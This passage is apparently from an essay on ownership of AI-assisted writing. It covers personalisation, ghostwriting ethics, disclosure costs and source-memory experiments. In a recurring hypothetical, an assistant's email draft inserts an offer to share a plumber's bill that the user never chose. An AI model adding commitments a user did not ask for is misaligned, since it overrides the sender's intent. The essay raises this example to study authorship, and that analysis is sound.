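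Correcting only grammar and spelling did much less damage to the author's voice. Telling the model to preserve that voice while improving the writing helped little, and most of the loss detected by the style-sensitive program remained. Malik and Awan mainly used a very small model, though GPT-4o-mini and a version of Gemini gave similar results. A stronger model working from many samples of a person's writing might preserve more.

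These figures describe what a program can recognise. A sister will know from the content who sent an email about the family dog, however bland the prose. The writer may also still feel that a text is hers after it loses her measurable style. She may be unaware of her habits with commas and small connecting words, and may judge a draft by a few features she does notice, such as its warmth or formality. A five-point summary like the one Zhang and colleagues used could capture those features but miss most of the habits that identify her. A personalised draft could then feel like her own while remaining almost anonymous to a program. An experiment could test this by measuring both felt ownership and recognisability in the same texts.

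### Why personalisation does not always work

Draxler and colleagues found earlier that personalisation alone did not make people feel more ownership of short AI-written postcards. Several explanations could reconcile this with the later result.

The most plausible explanation for the difference is that style matters more when a suggestion has to fit among the writer's own sentences. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people wrote most of the text themselves, so a sentence in the wrong voice would have stood out. A postcard that arrives complete has no sentences by the writer to clash with. People given a complete text may also already think of it as the machine's, in which case a familiar tone would not change much. The models differed too, since GPT-3 was much less able to follow instructions about style than GPT-4o. The two postcard studies were also small enough to have missed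 a modest benefit. The later experiment found no significant benefit for the proposal, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

Personalisation can also use facts about a person instead of her style. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) had an AI model build small apps to help people walk more, eat better or spend less time on their screens. All 300 participants answered questions about what motivated them and what mattered in their lives, but the researchers passed the answers to the model for only some of them. Everybody therefore put in the same effort beforehand, which avoids one weakness of the writing experiment. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants could ask for changes to the finished app.

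People whose app used their answers to personalise its output felt more ownership than people whose app offered neither personalisation nor revisions, by 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.77). Ownership was one of eleven outcomes that the researchers compared without correcting for the number of tests, so the difference could be due to chance. It also did not appear among people who had both personalisation and the chance to revise, which is puzzling if personalisation reliably increases ownership.

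Revising had no detectable effect on ownership by itself. This seems to conflict with the idea that control makes things feel like one's own, and with the accounts of Wei and colleagues' respondents, who valued going back and forth with a model. The reason may be that each request made the model rebuild the whole app from the original plan, without seeing the current version or any earlier request. A participant who asked for a larger button could therefore get a different app. People who asked for more revisions reported less ownership, but they may have asked for more because they disliked what they had.

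The result involves a step-counting app rather than a message someone has to answer for, but it is still a useful warning for writing tools that offer to "try again". If the tenant asks for a shorter email and the assistant rewrites every sentence, she has made a choice but has a new text to read. She would have more control if she could delete one sentence and leave the rest unchanged than if she regenerated the email several times.

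### Speaking through a communication aid

Some people who cannot speak, or who have little control over their hands, communicate by selecting letters, words or stored phrases on a device that speaks or sends the result. They select by touching the screen, pressing a switch or looking at the item they want. This is slow, so a language model that turned a few words into a full sentence could help them more than it would help most people. The model's wording would also be in nearly everything other people hear from them. None of the experiments above tested such an aid, but they suggest what might affect whether its sentences feel like the user's own.

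In Joshi and Vogel's study, people felt the least ownership when they typed three words. Most of those participants typed the three nouns that the experimenters had given them, and had chosen neither the subject nor the plot. Their low scores therefore don't show how people would feel about a sentence whose content they had specified in a few words.

Suppose the tenant typed with her eyes and entered "not Thu, Tues ok". The aid could write, "I'm afraid Thursday doesn't work for me, but Tuesday would be fine." The model would have supplied the courtesy and the grammar, but both decisions in the sentence would be hers. If the aid added an offer to share the plumber's bill, that decision would not be hers, no matter how many letters she had typed.

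Users of these aids may also compare the result with what they would have managed without the aid. Participants in the writing experiments could have written the text themselves, whereas someone using an aid might otherwise have cut the message down to "Tues" or let the conversation move on. Wei and colleagues found that people can feel strong ownership of things they could not have made alone. Only 42% of respondents were sure that they could have done their high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two respondents had long wanted to produce illustrated books but could not draw, and AI let them make the pictures they had imagined. They cherished these projects, though, and people may not feel as attached to a reply to a landlord.

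Real ownership of a sentence does not require typing it. A person who enters four words and gets back a full sentence can still know what it says, endorse it and give reasons for it. Changing the sentence is harder if she types slowly. A fast typist can replace a sentence that makes an unwanted promise in seconds, but someone who enters ten words a minute needs more than a minute to replace a twelve-word sentence, and other people in a conversation may not wait. She may keep a sentence because it is nearly right. Offering her several versions helps only if they differ in what they say as well as in tone.

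The history of facilitated communication shows that a user can appear to accept a message that doesn't convey her meaning. Researchers could test for this by adapting the picture-naming test that exposed the facilitators' mistake. They would show the user a picture that the model has no information about and check whether the message describes it correctly. A correct description would show that the message conveyed the user's meaning, but not that she felt the words were hers.

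Researchers could study that feeling by asking people who use these aids to send messages in three ways: spelling out every word, choosing the content in a few keystrokes and letting the model word it, and accepting a message whose content the model chose. If people felt nearly as much ownership of the abbreviated messages as of the ones they spelled out, choosing the content would be enough to sustain the feeling. If they felt no more ownership than they did of the messages the model chose, they would be giving up some of that feeling for speed, and each user would have to decide when to do so.

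## Ghostwriting and signing text that does not feel like yours

People signed words they had not written long before language models existed. In ghostwriting, one person writes a text that appears under another's name, usually for pay and often without credit. For example, a president who tells a speechwriter what to argue for chooses the speech's content but not its wording. Scholars have argued about the ethics of ghostwriting since at least the 1950s. Their arguments also apply to AI drafts, because a person using one, like a ghostwriter's client, has to decide whether to sign sentences that may not feel like their own.

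### Who has the ideas and who drafts

Alexander Hamilton drafted much of George Washington's Farewell Address, but the White House did not hire anyone mainly to write speeches until the 1920s. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) describes how drafting then became separate from decision-making. John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, was also one of his top advisers. Since Lyndon Johnson's presidency, speechwriters have been specialists who often have little contact with the president or with policy.

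Świątczak-Wasilewska also surveyed 20 speechwriters, most of whom worked for governments or companies. One who wrote for a Swedish prime minister described hours of conversation, after which the prime minister would object to anything he did not want to say. Another, who wrote for the Canadian government, said a speaker's authenticity was "often edited out by the approval process". A speaker can therefore approve a speech after shaping all or almost none of it.

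In memoirs, the client supplies her experiences and the ghostwriter turns them into a story. Turner (2023), in *An In-Depth Exploration of the Field of Book Ghostwriting*, interviewed 20 clients and the heads of five agencies, and several interviewees wanted a writer who would contribute ideas as well as prose. Boston University's *The hidden process behind many genuine celebrities* reports on a study by Michel Anteby and Nicholas Occhiuto, who interviewed more than 70 ghostwriters and concluded that the relationship has a third party, the client's "crafted self", the public character that the writer and client build together.

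Executives commonly leave drafting to their communications staff. *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?* (Gallicano, Brett and Hopp, 2013) surveyed 291 public relations practitioners about blogs published under executives' names. About 71% accepted undisclosed ghostwriting if the executive supplied the ideas and approved the content. Among those whose organisations had blogs, 54% said the named authors did not write them.

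In medical ghostwriting, a drug company pays a firm to draft a journal article, which academic researchers then sign. The company may also have designed the trial and analysed the data.

| Text | Source of the ideas | Who drafts | Who approves | What readers expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Speaker, advisers and speechwriter | Speechwriter | Speaker, often after officials | That staff helped |
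| Celebrity memoir | The client's life, with the ghostwriter's ideas | Ghostwriter | Client | Often, that a professional helped |
| Executive's letter or blog | Ideally the executive | Communications staff | Executive | Opinions differ |
| Ghostwritten medical paper | Often the drug company | Hired medical writer | Named researchers, often with the company | That the named researchers did the work |

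### The dispute over deception

Ernest Bormann, a scholar of communication, argued in 1961 that ghostwriting deceives audiences in much the same way as plagiarism. He thought people should be able to take a speech as evidence of the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement". Brandt's *Who's the President?* (2007) opens with a similar point from the congressman Dennis Kucinich. Rival presidential candidates had used ghostwriters for their campaign books, and he asked who the president is if the president has a ghostwriter.

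Deborah Brandt (2014) interviewed people who write for a living, including veteran ghostwriters, for *The Rise of Writing*. She draws attention to time as well as ability, observing that a client saves time by hiring a ghostwriter but "often still gets credit for having put in that time" (quoted in Grimm, 2022, *Ghostwriting as a Critical Lens*).

Linda Riley and Stuart Brown (1996) contrasted Bormann's position with two defences, one of which treats the ghostwriter as a specialist like any other. An American speechwriter in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey compared a speaker who hires a writer to a patient who hires a surgeon to remove a gall bladder. The comparison justifies getting help but not concealing it, because the patient does not claim to have performed the operation.

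The other defence, which speechwriters favour, is that the speech belongs to the speaker because she adopts it. In Goffman's terms, she is its principal but not its author. On this view, the speech is insincere only if the speaker does not believe it, whatever the writer believes. One atheist speechwriter had no objection to ending a speech with an appeal to God, since he was expressing the speaker's thoughts and not his own.

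It is easier to assume that clients adopt the words written for them than to verify it. The speechwriters in the survey, whom Świątczak-Wasilewska found through professional conferences, were describing their own trade. They have an interest in believing that their clients mean what they say. The media critic Dan Kennedy, quoted in ProRhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?*, points out that a politician at least has to speak the words of a speech. A newspaper article might appear under her name without her ever seeing it. Sending an AI draft is closer to the newspaper article, because a person can send it without reading it.

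Style doesn't show that the signer has adopted the words either, because speechwriters deliberately imitate their clients. A speech can sound exactly like an executive who has barely looked at it. One veteran corporate speechwriter listed reproducing a client's style among his professional skills (Bruss, 2011, *Ghosting Authenticity*).

Defenders also say that readers know the convention and so are not deceived, which is true of only some kinds of writing. Language Log's *"Plagiarism" vs. "ghostwriting" again* observes that nobody would be surprised that staff wrote Barack Obama's speeches. But it also describes a newspaper column that poorly paid graduate students wrote under a university president's name, which would have surprised its readers. The rules differ even within one university. Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* (2010) accepts that staff may write a president's speeches and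 editorials, but notes that the university would punish others for doing the same thing.

Most of the evidence about what readers accept comes from people other than readers. The 71% in the survey by Gallicano and colleagues were practitioners, some of whom produce ghostwritten blogs. *What Do Blog Readers Think?* surveyed readers and found that those who read nonprofit organisations' blogs tended to object. Turner found that the stigma of using a ghostwriter was declining, but some clients refused to be interviewed because they feared exposure, so the people most ashamed of using a ghostwriter were the least likely to be in the sample.

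Jerry Tarver, who wrote about speechwriting in the 1980s, argued that most speeches would lose much of their effect if speakers ended by thanking their writers. If he was right, knowing that speechwriters exist is not quite the same as thinking about one while listening. However, an actor who stopped to thank the playwright would also spoil the scene, and no one would conclude that the audience had a false impression before then.

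People can accept a ghostwritten text as their own and still help deceive its readers by signing it. In the 1920s, staff at a glass machinery company prepared an article praising its invention, and the president of a glassworkers' union signed it. The company used the article to help persuade the US Patent Office to grant a patent. The union president may have agreed with every word, but the article was useful because readers thought it came from someone with no stake in the machine. In *Kingsland v. Dorsey* (1949), a Supreme Court case about the conduct of one of the lawyers involved, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that ghostwriting had "debased the intellectual currency", but he dissented from the decision against the lawyer because nobody had been punished for the practice before.

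### A speech, a condolence note and a drug trial report

Ghostwriting can mislead readers about the signer's ability, her sincerity, or the interests behind the text. How much each matters depends on why people are reading.

The defence works best for a political speech, because listeners want to know what the speaker will do, and she commits herself by delivering the speech. They may overestimate her eloquence, but they can also hear her answer questions without a script. Ghostwriting is harder to defend when the hidden writer has a stake in the policy. Speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey who rejected Bormann's general objection were still concerned about politicians delivering speeches written by lobbyists or sponsors.

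Adopting the text does not solve the problem with a condolence note. Suppose a man signs a machine-written letter to a widow and sincerely agrees that her husband was kind. The letter does not mislead her about his opinion, but she may take it as a sign that he sat down and thought about her husband. Brandt's point about time matters more here than literary ability. A printed sympathy card avoids the problem because the widow can see that he did not write the verse, and any sentence he adds by hand is plainly his.

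Disclosing a machine's help corrects the false impression of who wrote a message but may not make the message acceptable. After a shooting at Michigan State University in 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University sent students a message about caring for one another, with a line at the bottom crediting ChatGPT. Because students knew where the words had come from, the message seemed to them to lack the care it recommended. They objected, and the office apologised.

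For a drug trial report, readers need to know whether the data are sound and whether anyone with a financial interest shaped the conclusions. The prose could come from a professional without misleading anyone about either. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors therefore defines authorship by contribution and responsibility. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

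- She contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
- She drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
- She gave final approval to the version to be published.
- She agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

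A researcher can be an author without having written a sentence, because the second condition accepts critical review in place of drafting. But someone who only lends her name to a finished paper fails the first condition, even if she sincerely approves of it. Medical writers who only help with the prose belong in the acknowledgments, as does a note about AI writing assistance. A chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the work. ICMJE (2026) has since expanded this guidance with a section on AI in publishing.

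These conditions come close to real ownership, since they require involvement, approval and a willingness to answer for the work. But they don't require authors to feel that the paper is their own, so a statistician could feel no attachment to an article and still qualify as an author.

Journals cannot easily tell whether researchers follow authorship rules. In 2007, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues compared the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials with the published reports. In 33 of them, they found evidence that the author list left out someone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the paper. Most of the missing people were statisticians, who knew how the company had handled the data, rather than hired writers.

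### Four ways to get a postcard

Research on human ghostwriting covers customs and ethics at length but includes little on how it feels to sign another person's words. Draxler and colleagues measured something close to this feeling for AI text and recorded whose name people put on it. In their first study, in July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards to a friend from an imaginary trip to New York, using a different method for each. They uploaded the postcards to a blog-like website, where they typed the author's name into an empty box.

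| Method | What the participant could do | Named the AI as an author |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Write the whole text | 0 of 30 |
| Editing | Change up to 30 words of an AI text | 7 of 30 |
| Choosing | Pick one of three AI texts | 6 of 30 |
| Getting | Accept a single AI text | 7 of 30 |

Participants then answered the question "To whom should this text belong?" on a scale from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). All three AI methods shifted answers well towards the AI, compared with participants writing the text themselves. Most participants still put only their own name on the AI postcards. Draxler and colleagues call this combination the AI ghostwriter effect.

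The data only partly support their conclusion that more influence over a text brings more ownership. Editing gave participants a stronger sense of control than choosing or getting, but ownership did not differ reliably among the three AI methods. With only 30 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. People who felt more in control did claim slightly more ownership. A 10-point shift towards "me" on the control scale went with a shift of about 2 points on the ownership scale (coefficient 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.37).

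Changing a few words may make people feel entitled to a share of the byline, although the numbers behind this are tiny. All seven people who named the AI after editing a text also named themselves or another human, whereas six of the seven who named it after getting a text they didn't edit named only the AI.

Participants gave several reasons for not mentioning the AI. Some called it a tool for saying what the writer wanted. One thought it was fine as long as the person reviewed the text before sending it, and another compared it to the human writers who had long produced uncredited content. Others expected recipients to be offended that they had not bothered to write for themselves. This last reason suggests that recipients would want to know about the AI, whereas calling it a tool implies that there is nothing to disclose.

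Thirteen of the 30 said that disclosing AI help should be mandatory. For any given method of making the postcards, about half as many had disclosed it on their own. They answered this question two days later, so some may not have thought about disclosure when they filled in the box.

### An AI and a ghostwriter called Sasha

In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues ran a second study to find out whether people treat AI and human ghostwriters differently. Each of the 96 participants received two finished postcards that they could not edit. The researchers said that an AI had written one and a person called Sasha the other, but GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants chose the author or authors from a list that included their own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and "Sasha".

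Participants claimed slightly more ownership of the postcard they attributed to the AI than of the one they attributed to Sasha, the human ghostwriter (d = 0.21, p = 0.043). They felt equally in control of both. They credited the AI on 71 of 96 postcards (74%) and Sasha on 79 of 96 (82%).

Draxler and colleagues report that the difference in credit was highly significant, with a McNemar χ² of 31.92, but that figure cannot come from these totals. McNemar's test counts only the people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. If *b* people credited only the human and *c* credited only the AI, then:

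χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The totals give *b* − *c* = 8 (79 − 71), so *b* + *c* is at least 8 and χ² is at most 64/8 = 8. But χ² could be as low as 1.5, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The published totals therefore don't establish that people were more willing to credit a human than an AI.

The contrast between the two studies is much larger. At most 23% of participants named the AI when given an empty box, but 74% did so when it appeared on a list. The list probably reminded people that they could credit a machine and made it seem normal to do so. The second study differed in other ways too, including that it added a human ghostwriter and took place a few days after ChatGPT's release. Even so, the results suggest that people often omit the AI because of how the form is designed rather than because of a settled wish to hide it.

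Felt and declared authorship also differed when people thought a human, Sasha, had written the text. How far people thought the text belonged to the ghostwriter correlated only weakly with whether they credited that ghostwriter (0.24 for the AI and 0.26 for Sasha). People who thought the text belonged to the ghostwriter often left the ghostwriter out of the byline.

### Whose text should it be?

The main question in both studies is who *should* own the text. A person may answer based on her feelings, but she may also consider fairness, effort or copyright. Someone who feels no connection to a postcard might answer "me" because she believes software cannot own anything, while someone who has grown fond of it might answer "Sasha" because Sasha did the work.

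Participants may have claimed less ownership of Sasha's postcard than of the AI's because they recognised a human ghostwriter's rights, not because the AI's text felt more like their own. One participant wanted to credit human ghostwriters because "it is their intellectual property", and another said that a person, unlike an AI system, is not a tool. If many people reasoned like this, they would claim less ownership of Sasha's postcard even if both texts felt equally foreign.

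The scale also lets participants assign more ownership to one party only by assigning less to the other. They cannot say that a text belongs fully to both, as two songwriters might say of a song, or that it belongs to neither. To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask whether the text feels like the participant's own, who wrote it, who has a right to it, and whose name should appear on it.

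AI help also lowered ratings of ownership in the experiments by Joshi and Vogel and by Dhillon and colleagues, so the drop does not depend on this one question. The evidence on declared authorship is less consistent. Most students with unlimited access to a model in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* were unsure about submitting their essays as their own work. Students worry about breaking rules on cheating, but nobody enforces such rules for postcards. The ghostwriter effect probably depends heavily on what people think someone promises by putting their name on that kind of text.

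Little was at stake with the postcards, since participants had not been to New York and did not send the cards to anyone. Draxler and colleagues expect people to be less willing to credit an AI when the stakes are higher, because they would lose more by admitting they used it. But higher stakes could also make people more careful about what they claim.

### What it costs to say so

The participants who feared offending their readers had some reason to. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, investment funds and others who either disclosed using AI or said nothing about it. Disclosure consistently lowered trust, even when it was worded differently or made compulsory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology.

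Readers seem to doubt a sender's sincerity more when they believe AI wrote more of the message. For *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, Cardon and Coman (2025) asked about 1,100 professionals to judge a manager's message of congratulation. When they believed the manager had used a little AI help, 83% considered the manager sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when they believed AI had done most of the writing. Readers value the thought behind congratulations, so the drop may be smaller for a routine message, such as one about a meeting room.

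Silence also carries a risk, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use. A sender who cared only about her reputation would compare the cost of disclosing, *D*, with the cost of exposure, *E*, multiplied by its probability, *p*. She would do better to stay silent whenever:

p < D / E

If a sender would lose twice as much trust by being caught using machine-written text as by disclosing it, she would disclose only if she thought the chance of being caught was above 50%. That chance is probably far lower for most private emails. Senders therefore have an incentive to say nothing, even if readers would prefer to know.

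That calculation leaves out what the reader needs. Someone deciding whether to prescribe a drug has a strong claim to know who analysed the trial, even if disclosure hurts the company. The tenant's landlord has a much weaker claim to know who chose the phrase "thank you for your email". He mainly needs to know whether she means the offer to share the cost of the plumber, and he couldn't learn that from a label reading "written with AI".

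A more informative disclosure would describe what the signer did. Gallicano and colleagues quote a suggested notice for executives' blogs in which the executive admits to not writing the posts but adds, "I do read them and I stand behind them". In another suggested notice, the executive says the thoughts are their own and names the employee who puts them into words. Readers of the first notice learn that the executive has adopted the text, and readers of the second also learn where the ideas came from. The tenant could not honestly have put either notice on her email, because she had skimmed past the offer and the offer had not been her idea.

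## What people remember about who wrote what

A sender who wants to be honest about AI help has to remember what the AI did. That is easy when she presses Send. If an employer, a journal or a court asks her months later, she has to rely on source memory, which is memory of where an idea or sentence came from. People can remember a sentence well and still be wrong about who wrote it.

### Working out where a memory came from

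*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out in full the source monitoring framework, the leading account of source memory. On this account, memories carry no label of origin, so people infer the origin from what a memory contains, such as sights and sounds, a time and place, a feeling, or traces of mental effort. The tenant will conclude that she wrote the refusal if she remembers searching for a tactful way to refuse Thursday, and will credit the assistant if she remembers the sentence appearing in a chat window. When these details have faded, people rely on rougher clues, such as how familiar an idea seems or how easily it comes to mind.

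Most of these judgements are quick and automatic. People can also check them by reasoning ("I knew nothing about leases then, so I can't have thought of that"), but they often don't. Remembering a source is generally harder than remembering the item, and *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that people are less accurate when the sources are very similar. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports experiments in which similarity and distraction both affected how readily people mistook others' responses for their own. An edited AI draft has few details that help people tell the sources apart, because the person's words and the machine's are on the same subject, in the same font and often in the same sentence.

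### Taking ideas and giving them away

People sometimes present another person's idea believing it to be their own, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested this in the laboratory in 1989. According to an account quoted in The Marginalian (2014), students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category. When they then tried to recall only their own examples, 75% included at least one that someone else had given. When they had to come up with new examples, 70% repeated at least one old one.

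Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a much lower figure for the same experiments, 3 to 9% of cases. The two figures are compatible because a small error rate adds up over many answers. Someone with a 7% chance of error on each of sixteen answers has about a 69% chance of making at least one error (1 − 0.93¹⁶), if the errors are independent.

Some of those errors may have been guesses. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016), Hollins, Lange and colleagues point out that Brown and Murphy required a fixed number of answers, so participants who ran out may have written down examples they doubted were theirs. The effect also occurs with a computer partner. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had.

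People also mistakenly credit their own ideas to others. The usual experiment cannot detect this because it asks people only for their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of participants take turns naming things such as fruits and sports. Half the participants later tried to recall their own answers, and the other half tried to recall their partner's. The second group mistakenly included about twice as many of their own answers as the first group did of their partner's.

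People remember their own answers better, so more of them come to mind whichever list they are trying to write. This can make people look more generous with credit than they are. When Hollins and colleagues allowed for this, the difference nearly disappeared. After a week, participants had misattributed their own ideas about 27% of the time and their partner's about 24% of the time. Unless something biases them, people seem about as likely to credit their own idea to someone else as to claim someone else's idea.

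### Improving somebody else's idea

Working on an idea can affect whether people later remember it as their own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), groups of four students suggested unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student then wrote three improvements to some of the group's ideas, imagined others, and did nothing further with the rest. A week later, the students tried to recall the ideas they had suggested themselves. A second experiment used suggestions for improving the university, the city centre and student life.

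| What the student had done with the ideas | Share of recalled ideas that were someone else's, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved them | About 36% | About 41% |

These are shares of the ideas that students listed as their own, and the lists were short. Each condition contained twelve ideas from other people. In the first experiment, the average student claimed about 0.3 of the twelve after doing nothing with them and about 1.4 after improving them, so students didn't claim most of the ideas, even those they had improved.

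The Plymouth group has tested several explanations for the effect. Richer detail is not enough to cause it, because people who imagined ideas that someone else had already improved did not claim them unusually often. Quality does not explain it either. Telling participants that judges had rated some ideas as excellent did not change which ideas they recalled as their own, but the number of improvements did. The improvements also don't have to suit the person making them. Perfect and Stark asked students for some improvements that would appeal to themselves and others that would appeal to someone over 65, and both had the same effect.

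Researchers conclude that improving someone else's idea leads people to mistake it for their own. Improving an idea requires a person to come up with something, just as having the original idea does, and it leaves similar traces of mental work in memory. A week later, the person infers from those traces that the idea was theirs. Wanting to get it right does little to prevent the mistake. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) found the same pattern even when they offered people money to avoid plagiarism.

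Improving an idea can even reverse the usual direction of error. In an experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones (*Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, 2009), described by Hollins and colleagues, participants credited their own unimproved ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's as their own. When the ideas had been improved, the second error was more common.

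Editing an AI draft often means improving it. Suppose the tenant had noticed the offer to share the plumber's bill and changed it to "I could pay up to £30 if you send me the invoice". She would have chosen only the limit and the condition, but by the summer she might well remember the whole offer as her idea.

### Forty ideas and a test a week later

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember who produced what when they work with a chatbot. The 184 participants, from Britain and the United States, each received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas for each, using one to three keywords per idea. They worked alone on half the problems and used a chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini on the other half, where they could only paste the chatbot's words and delete from them.

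Participants then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. This produced four combinations: both idea and sentence from the person, both from the chatbot, and two mixtures.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. Few had guessed there would be a memory test. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the wording. The original keywords did not appear.

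| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. Zindulka and colleagues mainly describe the differences between conditions as changes in odds. Compared with ideas that people had and expanded alone, the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence.

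Lower odds do not mean that accuracy fell by the same percentage. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, then:

odds = p / (1 − p)

At baseline, people were right 92.4% of the time, which is odds of 0.924/0.076, or about 12.2 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves about 0.61 to 1. Converting back gives 0.61/1.61, or about 38%, which matches the table. Accuracy therefore fell by about 55 percentage points.

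Participants also forgot more of the work when they had used AI. They recognised about 98% of the sentences when both idea and wording were theirs, but 88% when both came from the chatbot. They also wrongly said they remembered working on 39% of the unseen sentences about familiar problems, although Zindulka and colleagues had put a distinctive invented name in each.

### Whom people credited by mistake

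Because each question had only two possible answers, the table also shows the direction of the errors. When the AI supplied the idea and participants wrote the sentence, they credited themselves with the idea in 62% of answers (100 − 37.7). When participants had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, they credited the AI with the idea in 36% of answers.

People said "my own idea" 62% of the time in the first case and 64% of the time in the second, so their answers were almost no guide to who had really had the idea. In mixed work, the 64% accuracy may mostly reflect a tendency to answer "mine", even though it looks better than chance.

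Participants may have inferred the source of an idea partly from the sentence that expressed it. If they had written the sentence, they were much more likely to claim the idea as well. Some of those claims are defensible. One participant received the keywords "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and wrote a sentence about buildings, roads and utilities that could withstand floods, storms and heatwaves. Anyone reading that sentence a week later could reasonably think that much of the idea was the participant's. The same overlap would occur in ordinary writing, because most people are still developing their ideas when they start writing.

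To separate remembering from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each answer as the result of a series of steps. The person either recognises the sentence or does not. If she recognises it, she either remembers the source or guesses. Let *s* be the probability of remembering the source and *g* the probability of guessing "AI" otherwise. For a sentence she recognises, the chances of a correct answer are:

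AI's contribution: s + (1 − s) × g

person's contribution: s + (1 − s) × (1 − g)

| | Remembered the source (s) | Guessed "AI" otherwise (g) | Correct if from AI | Correct if from the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.39 | 0.43 | 65% | 74% |
| Sentences | 0.62 | 0.60 | 85% | 77% |

According to the model, people remembered where an idea came from only about two times in five, and many of their other correct answers were lucky guesses. The model also shows that when people were unsure, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea with no remembered details feels like one's own thought, while a fluent sentence seems like something a chatbot would write.

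The model cannot confirm that mixed work is the hardest to remember, because it uses the same pair of probabilities for every combination. It also did not reproduce how strongly answers about the same items depended on one another. A lean of 0.43 is far too small to explain why people claimed 62% of the AI ideas they had expanded themselves.

The results for sentences may overstate memory too. The sentences were on the screen, and 58% of participants said they used clues such as tone, grammar or British spelling. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people who try to spot AI text usually do little better than chance. But those people are judging strangers' writing, and people may recognise their own more easily.

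### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants could not tell which of their answers were likely to be wrong. When the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they identified the idea's source correctly less than 40% of the time, but their average confidence was 80 out of 100. In this condition, they were slightly more confident when wrong than when right.

At the end, participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These figures are relative, so someone who scored 60% on ideas would typically have guessed about 67%. The comparison is approximate because the score also counted unseen sentences that participants had correctly rejected. Participants' estimates of their accuracy on ideas were almost unrelated to their actual accuracy.

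Remembering who wrote what may have been harder in the experiment than in everyday writing in one respect, since participants switched between working alone and using AI dozens of times in about 75 minutes, on problems in which they had no stake. The tenant wrote a single email about her own kitchen. But she might have to remember it months later, and nobody has measured how source memory for AI-assisted work changes over that time.

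### Disclosing from memory

Institutions sometimes ask for this kind of memory. Zindulka and colleagues note that a journal may require authors to disclose AI help with manuscripts they drafted before the rule existed, and that a court may ask lawyers which parts of an old filing a machine wrote. Suppose a consultant's report contains ten of her own ideas and ten from an AI, all in her own words. If the experimental figures applied to her and she listed the AI's ideas from memory a week later, she would include about four of the AI's ten and one of her own, and she could sincerely believe the list was accurate.

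A false disclosure is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. In the study by Draxler and colleagues, the people who left the AI off their postcards knew that it had written them, but someone who leaves it out a week later may sincerely believe the idea was hers. Someone who overstates the AI's part may lose credit she deserves. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose details of AI use from memory and recommends documenting the work from the start.

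Editing a draft gives people more control over it and can make it feel more like their own, but research on improving ideas suggests that it also makes them more likely to forget where the ideas came from. Forgetting the source need not reduce their real ownership, which does not depend on who thought of an argument first.

Forgetting who wrote something matters more when the draft contains a factual claim. Suppose the assistant had written that tenants normally share the cost of small repairs, and the tenant had reworded the sentence. Months later, she might remember the claim as something she knew about her lease, and so see no reason to check it.

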